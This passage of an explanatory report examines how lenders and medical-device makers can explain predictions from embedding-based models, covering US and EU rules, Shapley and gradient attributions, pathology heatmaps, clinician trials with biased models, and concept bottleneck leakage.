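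The CFPB argues that the Act's text lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination laws. The old regulation relied instead on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report according to which courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) describes the first, which the National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. The two sides will exchange written arguments until January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association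 of community developers filed the second on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which along with the Legal Defense Fund represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, had already criticized the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

Lenders still may not discriminate deliberately, including by using neutral variables as proxies for sex or race. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact in mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and in other loans under the laws of many large states. Private plaintiffs may also try to bring disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

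For other lenders, the rule makes opacity matter more. A regulator could previously start from approval rates, but to show that a lender uses a proxy, the regulator now needs evidence of what the model relies on. An embedding makes that evidence hard to find. As the chest X-ray research showed, a probe that accurately predicts sex from the embedding would be weak evidence that the model relies on sex. Better tests need data on past borrowers' sex or race, which the lender may not have.

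Venable also expects lenders outside housing to experiment more with machine learning and with variables engineered from unusual data. Some may test less for disparate impact, partly to avoid producing analyses that an opponent could use in court. A lender that did both would have a model that is harder to interpret and would know less about its effects.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are mainly concerned with whether a model could cause losses or bad decisions. The current US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor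 model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

Under this guidance, a bank may show that a model's design is sound by evaluating the theory behind it. The regulators accept that other evidence, such as measures of interpretability or benchmarking against other models, can be more practical for some models. A bank could therefore support an opaque credit model built on embeddings by showing that it beats a well-tuned gradient-boosting model on later applicants, without explaining any single prediction.

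Benchmarking alone isn't enough, since the regulators also describe comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as conditions change. Those comparisons would catch an error like TabPFN's underestimate of default rates, but they wouldn't show the bank what to write in an adverse action notice, so a model can satisfy its validators and still leave the lender in breach of Regulation B.

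The guidance also covers encoders from outside suppliers, because it applies to third-party data, parameter values and complete models. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods, but sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and checking that it stays reliable. A bank that knows nothing about an encoder's pretraining data falls short of this. Because the guidance is not binding, it gives the bank little leverage over a supplier that refuses to disclose this information, so the bank has to obtain it by contract or choose another encoder.

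The guidance also covers aggregate model risk, which the Federal Reserve attributes to dependencies among models and to shared assumptions, data or methods. A frozen encoder shared by many heads is a clear example. Suppose a bank gives its closest scrutiny to models that affect more than $1 billion of loans. Ten heads that each cover $200 million would fall below that threshold, but a fault in their shared encoder could affect $2 billion. The bank should therefore assess the encoder by everything that depends on it, and record in its model inventory which version each head uses. These steps address only errors shared within one bank, because its inventory would not show whether competitors rely on the same encoder.

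### Whether a transaction encoder counts as generative AI

The regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on a user's behalf) from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles apply to other kinds of AI, but the guidance doesn't define "generative", and some encoders are borderline cases.

Take a model that a bank has trained to predict a customer's next transaction, as Visa did with TREASURE. Let h(x) be the list of numbers it computes from a payment history x. A final layer U can turn these numbers into probabilities for every possible next transaction, while a separate head turns the same numbers into a risk of default:

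p(next transaction | x) = softmax(U·h(x))

p(default | x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

The softmax function converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The bank can use the model to generate an invented customer by repeatedly drawing a transaction from the first distribution and adding it to the history. If the bank instead discards U and keeps only the second equation, the model generates nothing, but h is the same in both cases.

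The guidance is better read as covering the pipeline. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, and a default risk is such an estimate. Purpose and use also determine much of a model's risk under the guidance. One could argue that the encoder is still out of scope, because the exclusion is worded in terms of models, not uses, and the bank built this one as a generative model.

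A boundary based on the pretraining task would also have odd results. Revolut pretrained PRAGMA to fill in hidden parts of a history rather than to predict the next event. A bank could use either kind of encoder for the same credit decision, with much the same risks, but only one would clearly be covered.

Even if the guidance excluded the encoder, it would still cover the head, which is an ordinary statistical model. The quality of the head's inputs is part of its risk, so a proper validation would have to examine the embeddings. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to choose suitable controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces, on behalf of the three regulators, a public consultation on banks' use of AI, which may clarify whether the guidance covers the encoder.

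### Credit scores in the European Union

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the assessment was made.

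The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Publishing an encoder's parameters would clearly fail this test. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far changes to their personal data would have changed the result.

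A lender that uses embeddings can work out which changes to an applicant's payment history would have changed its decision, without knowing what any of the numbers in the embedding mean. It changes the history, runs the encoder and head again, and compares the scores. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8%, and an applicant's risk is 9%. If removing two overdrafts from her history lowers the risk to 6%, the lender can tell her that it would have accepted her without them. It still has to choose which changes to try, and some would produce a history that no real customer has.

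A company can't refuse on the ground that its model is a trade secret. According to the judgment, it must submit the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A lender whose encoder belongs to somebody else may therefore have to produce information it doesn't hold.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that don't depend on an individual's request. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so one encoder could serve both a high-risk credit head and a fraud head outside that category. The provider of a high-risk system must give the businesses that use it instructions that cover its accuracy and limits and, where applicable, help explain its output. The supplier of a component such as an encoder must agree in writing with the provider what information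 and technical access it will supply. But most components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so this duty would often not apply to a freely downloadable encoder.

When a lender bases a credit decision on a high-risk system, the Act also gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Patients whose doctors use an AI medical device don't have this right. Such devices generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Their makers then have the same kind of duty to inform the hospitals and doctors who use them.

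Lenders and device makers have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly requires evidence that a device works for its intended use. Makers of software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, for example, must describe each major component of the algorithm and report how the device performed in tests. A maker can describe an encoder as one such component, including its inputs and outputs, without explaining what any number in the embedding means.

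In 2024, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A maker can therefore follow the principles and still sell a device whose logic nobody can explain. Draft guidance from the FDA in January 2025 goes into more detail on the data behind a device and its performance in different groups of patients. The maker of a device that uses embeddings can follow most of these recommendations by testing the device and documenting its data, but this does not give a doctor the reason for a particular result.

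US law does reward explanations in one situation. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA regulation, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that applies a short list of rules to a patient's record could qualify. It would be harder for software that computes a score from an embedding of the same record to qualify, because the doctor can't review what led to the score. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however well its results are explained.

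The FDA has cleared at least one device built on a foundation model. In early 2025, the radiology software company Aidoc announced the clearance of a tool that uses its own foundation model to flag CT scans with rib fractures. Radiologists still read every scan, so if the tool misses a fracture, the main effect is a delay. The clearance is therefore weaker evidence that the FDA would clear devices whose output replaces a doctor's judgement.

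It is hard to tell how many other devices are built this way. In 2025, the FDA wrote on its public list of AI-enabled devices that it would explore ways to tag those that incorporate foundation models. A tag would let hospitals find such devices, but to detect shared errors they would also need to know which encoder and version each device uses.

The encoder's version also matters to the maker, because a significant change to a cleared device can require a new submission to the FDA. The agency can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, and the maker may then carry them out without another submission. A maker that gets its embeddings from another company's cloud service would have to make sure that the supplier can't replace the encoder outside such a plan.

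## Explaining a prediction after it has been made

A US lender that refuses an applicant has to find reasons for that decision, and an embedding doesn't supply them. The usual tool is attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. A separate program computes these scores afterwards, so the predictor doesn't change. An attribution is faithful if it describes what the model computed. An unfaithful one can still be plausible, meaning it matches what people expect the model to have done.

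### Shapley values

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all others have the values of a baseline, such as an average applicant. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

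φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. This amounts to switching the features from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature i switches.

Suppose a model predicts default risk from only missed payments and debt. It predicts 5% for an average applicant, 9% with this applicant's missed payments and average debt, 7% with her debt and average missed payments, and 15% with both of her own values. Changing missed payments from the average to her value adds 4 percentage points if done first and 15 − 7 = 8 if done second, so their Shapley value is the mean, 6. Debt adds 2 or 6, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values sum to 10 points, the gap between 5% and 15%. Changed separately, the features would add only 4 + 2 = 6 points. The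 other 4 come from their combination, and the method splits them equally between the two features.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model output for every possible set of features, which means four outputs for two features and about a million for 20. Programs such as SHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

### Numbers in the embedding or events in the history

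With a frozen encoder, the user has to choose which features to score. Scoring the embedding is easy. For a logistic-regression head and an average baseline, each dimension's contribution to the log odds is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. But a result such as "dimension 412 raised the risk" is no use in a refusal notice.

The alternative is to treat the encoder and head as one function, σ(w·E(x) + b), and score the raw inputs x. This requires running the encoder again for each altered input. A hospital that gets its embeddings from a cloud service can still do this by submitting altered scans, but it can't use methods that need the encoder's parameters.

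Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, point out that attribution scores are only as interpretable as the features they score, and a single pixel or word fragment means little to a doctor. Payment histories have the same problem. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Revolut's PRAGMA splits free text such as payment descriptions into pieces of words, so an attribution could single out half of a shop's name.

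The obvious remedy is to group small features into larger ones. Jin and colleagues asked experts which groupings make sense, such as anatomical structures in chest X-rays and organs in images of gallbladder surgery. The common automatic techniques matched these groupings poorly, so a person has to choose the groups.

### One refused loan

Suppose an applicant's records for the past six months show five overdrafts, six betting payments, seven cash withdrawals and wages of $2,000 a month. A toy encoder turns this history into two numbers:

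z₁ = 0.2 × overdrafts + 0.1 × betting payments = 1.6

z₂ = 0.5 × monthly wages in thousands − 0.1 × cash withdrawals = 0.3

The head computes z₁ − z₂ − 3.3 = −2.0, which σ converts into a default risk of 12%. The lender refuses anyone above 8%. (Lenders define default differently. The Nubank model in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.)

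An average applicant has the embedding (0.4, 1.0). Compared with that, z₁ raised this applicant's score by 1.2 and z₂ raised it by 0.7, which the lender can't put in a letter. It has to go back to the events and choose a baseline for them. Three candidates are:

- an average applicant, with one overdraft, two betting payments, five withdrawals and wages of $3,000
- someone the lender only just approved, with four overdrafts, two betting payments, six withdrawals and wages of $2,200
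- an empty history, with zero for everything

This encoder only adds up its inputs, so each Shapley value is simply the input's weight times the difference from the baseline.

| Input | Against the average applicant | Against someone just approved | Against an empty history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Betting payments | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Cash withdrawals | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
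| Wages | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

The main reason against the applicant is overdrafts in the first column and betting in the second. Wages are the second-largest reason against her in the first column but count in her favour in the third. All three columns are correct because each compares her with someone different. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts the first two comparisons, so a lender could give her either overdrafts or betting as the main reason.

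The main reason can also depend on how the lender groups the inputs. If the lender separates recent overdrafts from older ones and each group gets half of the 0.8, low wages become the main reason in the first column.

A real encoder also responds to combinations of events. If the attribution program deletes the overdrafts from a history but leaves the overdraft fees, the encoder receives a history that no customer could have, and its output may be meaningless. It would be better to delete the fees too, but someone must again decide which events belong together.

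Predictions are easier to explain when they are based on named variables. *Your Spending Needs Attention* reports that once Nubank's model learned from raw transactions, Nubank could drop 90% of the now-redundant hand-made transaction variables without losing performance. But those variables, such as average spending over a period, are the ones a lender could most easily name in a refusal letter.

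### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

The applicant may also want to know what to change, but Shapley values are a poor guide to this. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a risk of 10% at the baseline income of $2,000 and 6% at her income of $3,000. The Shapley value of income is then −4 percentage points, whatever the model predicts at other incomes. The predicted risk could keep falling as income rises, or it could be lowest at $2,900 and rise from there, in which case a small raise would increase her predicted risk.

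*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every feature attribution method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A linear method gives a feature that acts independently of the others the same score it would get alone. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, no test based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature raises the output. The same holds for telling whether a model responds at all to a small change in a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

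This is a worst-case result, so explanation methods might work better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that only examine small changes to the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. None of these networks used a foundation model, but adding a large encoder is unlikely to make the problem easier.

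The theorem doesn't rule out using Shapley values in refusal notices, which have to state what counted against the applicant but don't have to advise her on what to do next. For such advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. A lender could do the same to answer a request under EU law. Checking one specific change takes a single extra run, but broader questions require more. In one of their examples, detecting whether ten pixels can change an output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs, assuming the output can't change abruptly.

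*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose overdrafts and overdraft fees nearly always occur together. A head may rely on the overdrafts, and an equally accurate head retrained on slightly different data may rely on the fees. A faithful ranking has to change with the head, so two identical applicants could get different reasons before and after the retraining. The lender can avoid this by treating overdrafts and fees as one item, but the reason it gives will be less specific.

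### Gradients and the sanity checks of 2018

Another family of methods uses gradients. A gradient states how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For an image, the program computes this for each pixel and draws the result as a saliency map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner map. Integrated gradients, which is complete and linear like SHAP, instead averages them along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

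IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

The baseline is often a black image. A black pixel then gets a score of zero, since xⱼ − bⱼ = 0, even if it affects the prediction. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air is dark and the main sign of a collapsed lung is air between the lung and the chest wall.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two simple tests of faithfulness. The first replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful saliency map should change drastically, because the network no longer computes anything useful. The second trains a network on random labels. A faithful map of this network shouldn't highlight whatever distinguishes the real classes.

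Several popular methods failed the randomisation test, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), multiplying the gradient by the input still produced the outline of a photographed bird after randomisation. Such a map mostly shows the edges in the picture, which a program can find without any model.

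These checks are eight years old, and passing them is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the parameters change and still be wrong about which pixels mattered. They remain useful for frozen encoders because a user can replace only the head's weights with random ones and rerun the map with little computation. If the map for "cancer" barely changes, it shows what the encoder responds to in general and does not explain the cancer prediction.

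### Heatmaps over pathology slides

Pathology pipelines often produce heatmaps as a by-product of the pooling step. A small trainable network gives each tile's embedding zⱼ an attention weight aⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the vector for the whole slide is the weighted average

Z = Σ aⱼzⱼ

Software colours each tile by its attention weight, and many papers present the resulting image as an explanation. *SCALE* (2026), for instance, describes attention weights as a measure of each tile's relative contribution to the prediction.

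An attention heatmap can mislead because a tile's weight measures only how much of its embedding enters the average, not whether the tile raised or lowered the score. With a linear head, tile j contributes aⱼ(w·zⱼ) to the score, where aⱼ is the tile's attention weight, zⱼ is its embedding and w is the head's coefficient vector. Suppose a slide has three tiles with attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and w·zⱼ is −1, 4 and 1. Their contributions are −0.6, 1.2 and 0.1, so the slide scores 0.7 in favour of cancer. The heatmap shows the first tile brightest, although it counted against cancer. Drawing the contributions instead of the weights fixes this for a linear head, but heads with more layers have no such simple formula.

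The colouring can mislead too. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which drew such heatmaps for tissue images, rescaled each image's weights to run from 0 to 1. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) converted them to percentiles. Either way, every slide has a brightest region, even a healthy slide whose tiles have nearly equal weights. On tumour-free slides from Camelyon, *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found that attention heatmaps always contained strong false positive regions.

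One way to test a heatmap is to remove the tiles it ranks highest and measure how far the model's performance falls. If the heatmap is faithful, performance should fall much further than it does after removing random tiles. This test suits slides better than single images, because slides vary in their number of tiles anyway, while blanking out part of a single image gives the encoder something it has never processed.

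Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, used an existing test with known answers. Each example is a bag of images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They turned the images into embeddings with an encoder pretrained on photographs. A standard attention model predicted the labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.991. Its attention weights identified the digits that supported the label fairly well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.868. The area fell to 0.531 when the measure also covered digits that were evidence against the label.

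A nearly perfect model can have a poor explanation. Chraki and colleagues trained a second set of attention weights to find evidence against the prediction, which raised the combined measure to 0.897 and left accuracy about the same. On breast cancer slides, removing the most highly weighted tiles also reduced their model's performance more than the standard model's.

One alternative for models that hospitals already use is *xMIL* (2024), which passes the output score backwards through the network and gives each tile a positive or negative share. But Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, note that no heatmap shows how the model combines evidence from different regions. If a diagnosis depends on two kinds of tissue occurring together, a heatmap can highlight both without showing that neither would have been enough alone.

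Such tests are rarer than heatmaps. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, write that heatmaps are widely used to validate models and discover disease markers, yet their validity "has barely been investigated". *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) ran removal tests, but on only ten image patches. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) compared its heatmap with regions that pathologists had outlined. Good overlap shows that a heatmap is plausible, but a model that relied on the hospital's stain could produce the same overlap if the stain were strongest in the tumour. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) is more careful and calls its pathologist-reviewed heatmaps qualitative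 evidence.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these scores into a readable letter or report. It generates text that is likely to follow from its instructions, so whether the letter or report is faithful depends on what those instructions contain.

If the model writing the letter receives only the applicant's history and the decision, it has no information about how the credit model reached its score and can only guess from what usually leads to a refusal. For the applicant above, it might well write that her income was too low, because low income is a common reason. If it receives a list of attributions, the letter can be no more faithful than the list, and it may leave out an item or add one.

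A lender can test the writing step by swapping two entries in the list, such as overdrafts and wages, and checking that the letter changes to match. It can test the whole explanation by removing the overdrafts from the history and running the encoder and head again. If the letter named overdrafts as the main reason but the predicted risk hardly falls, the letter is unfaithful. Neither test requires the lender to judge how convincing the letter is, which would be a poor guide because language models write convincing letters whether or not they are faithful.

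When the language model makes the prediction itself, the reasons it gives are further generated text and need the same testing.

### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if its reader can't tell a good model from a bad one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They gave clinicians written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the study ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023, with nine cases per clinician. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

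The explanations were heatmaps on the patient's chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Diagnostic accuracy without AI was about 73%. That figure and most of the changes below come from the university's own account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The last figure below comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

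| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | about −9 |

Clinicians' accuracy fell from about 73% without the model to about 64% when they used a biased model with heatmaps. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, clinicians could have ignored the model and stayed near 73%. Accuracy was roughly two points higher with heatmaps whether the model was good or biased, and Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement with biased models was not significant. The heatmaps therefore did little to help clinicians work out when to distrust the model.

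Some of the heatmaps for the biased models clearly highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that thin bones suggest old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for illness. Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. The study used written cases and one kind of explanation, so clinicians who work with a model for months might learn to spot such patterns, or they might equally stop looking at the heatmaps.

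### Other trials with users

Other studies mostly leave the question of biased models open. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map added, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons read the scans under the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the scans again.

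Two other studies in that group relied on participants' opinions. In a survey, 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high ratings for trust and understandability. In an experiment, 118 people who weren't medical experts rated explanations that showed how an image would have to differ for the prediction to change higher than two kinds of attribution. High ratings are worrying if the explanations are unfaithful, because users would trust a model without good evidence.

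*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* is better designed to test the effect of an explanation's content. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. If doctors follow the recommended insulin dose just as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

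The closest equivalent in finance is *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), a study with fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, then with a model's score added, then with an explanation as well. They were more accurate with any of the three explanation methods, including SHAP, than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with only the data. The score may have lowered accuracy by encouraging quick decisions, and the explanations may have recovered part of that loss. A bank might accept lower accuracy in return for faster reviews, but it shouldn't assume that adding a score and an explanation will make careful analysts more accurate.

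### Explanations for developers

Before the Michigan study, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of this kind. A heatmap shows which region was important, but the doctor has to guess what in that region mattered, and people tend to guess that the model used what they would have used. They call this the interpretability gap. They recommend thorough validation as a better safeguard for decisions about individual patients, and consider explanations more useful for developing and auditing models.

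The strongest argument against rejecting attribution altogether is that it can reveal faults in a model. Using saliency maps, DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 detector relied on the markers in X-rays, which external testing alone would not have identified. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to tissue images.

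Unlike a doctor or loan officer, developers can look at thousands of explanations at once. One heatmap that highlights a shoulder bone means little, but if heatmaps highlight bones in 700 of 1,000 X-rays that a model labels as pneumonia, something is wrong. Developers can also test a suspicion, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved a marker from one image to another. An unfaithful attribution therefore wastes some of a developer's time on a false lead, but an applicant who receives one in a refusal letter cannot check it.

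A lender could do the same with its refused loans by computing attributions for 10,000 refusals and looking for events that shouldn't matter, such as payments to a particular pharmacy. It could then remove those payments from the histories, rerun the encoder and head, and count how many decisions change.

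## Replacing the embedding with features that people can name

A developer can rebuild a predictor so that its head works on named features, such as "irregular border" or "frequent overdrafts", instead of explaining the predictor afterwards. With a frozen encoder, one common method is to choose the features in advance and train a model to predict them from the embedding. Another is to use a program to split the embedding into simpler features, then work out what each one means.

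### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. For an embedding z,

c = g(z)

y = f(c)

The function g turns the embedding into a short list of concept scores, and f predicts the outcome from those scores alone. To train g, the developer needs examples labeled with those concepts, such as lung nodules whose borders radiologists have rated. A logistic regression or another simple model is usually enough for f. A doctor can interpret f's weights, unlike weights on an embedding, because the radiologists' ratings define what each score is supposed to mean.

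A user can also intervene on a concept, which means replacing its score and running f again. Suppose f computes the log odds of cancer as

2 × irregular border + 1 × solid texture − 3

and g gives a nodule 0.2 for irregular border and 1 for solid texture. The log odds are −1.6, a risk of 17%. If a radiologist looks at the scan and finds the border clearly irregular, she can set that score to 1. The log odds rise to 0 and the risk to 50%.

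*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that interventions can test a model as well as correct it. If f uses the concepts as an expert would, its predictions should become more accurate as users correct more concepts.

### When a concept score carries other information

The main weakness of these models is leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose half of all nodules have an irregular border, and irregular borders are equally common in malignant and benign nodules. The border is then no help in predicting cancer. But g might produce these scores for "irregular border":

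| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Smooth border | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score always rounds to the correct border label, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But a flexible f can learn to predict cancer from scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and no cancer from 0.8 and 0.1. It then predicts cancer perfectly even though the concept has nothing to do with cancer. If a radiologist confirms that a malignant nodule has an irregular border and replaces 0.9 with 1, her correct input removes the information f was using.

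*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one and y the label. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label to begin with. In the example, with equal numbers of malignant and benign nodules, the score removes all of the 1 bit of uncertainty and the true border removes none, so leakage is 1, the maximum.

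Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f would stop the leak here. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) accordingly defines leakage as what the exact scores add to the prediction once the yes-or-no concepts are known. Rounded scores can still leak information, because g's mistakes can also depend on the label.

Long concept lists make leakage worse. If g is linear, it multiplies the embedding by a matrix, c = Az. With as many concepts as the embedding has numbers, A usually has an inverse, and then

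w·z = w·(A⁻¹c)

so a linear f can reproduce any linear head on the original embedding, whatever names the concepts have. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a similar result for concepts chosen at random. If a linear head can separate the diagnoses using the embedding, it can very probably also do so using random concepts, once their number is of the same order as the embedding's length. High accuracy from a bottleneck with a thousand concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Fewer concepts let less through, but *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that even a few scores preserve some of the structure of the data.

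A developer can test for leakage by training a classifier to predict the label from only the concepts least related to it. If the classifier does better with the predicted concepts than with the true ones, the predicted concepts carry extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole bottleneck. But a low leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, three of which scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

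Some developers add such a bypass on purpose, giving f both the concepts and an unnamed part of the input. Nubank's later network is similar in that it combines an embedding with hand-made variables. In these models, the named variables explain only their own contribution to the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles will do badly if "scales" isn't on its list and no other information gets through. The paper calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to interventions. It proposes training f to predict well when a user has replaced all the concept scores with their true values.

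This may be good enough for a doctor who wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections. A lender, however, has to name the factors that counted in a refusal, and a reason based on a leaking concept would be false however well the concept responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model, whether it leaks or not, can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong for a model whose f receives only yes-or-no concepts. Such a model may be less accurate, but anyone can see everything that f received and calculate the prediction from it. The leaked information could also be a hospital signature. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them aside.

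### Eight concepts for lung nodules

*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) tests this approach on lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that are sometimes cancerous. It uses two frozen encoders. CT-FM, pretrained on whole CT scans, produces 512 numbers for each nodule, and FMCIB, which specialises in nodules, produces 4,096.

The concepts came from a public collection of 2,610 nodules, each rated by up to four radiologists on eight attributes, including spiculation (spikes radiating from the border), lobulation (a lobed outline), texture, and subtlety (how clearly the nodule stands out from the surrounding lung). For each encoder, Tushar and colleagues trained eight linear regressions to predict the median ratings. They then used an additive model to predict malignancy from the eight scores and the nodule's size. They trained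 this model on 5,302 nodules from a US screening trial and tested it externally on 2,487 nodules from Duke University, 264 of them malignant.

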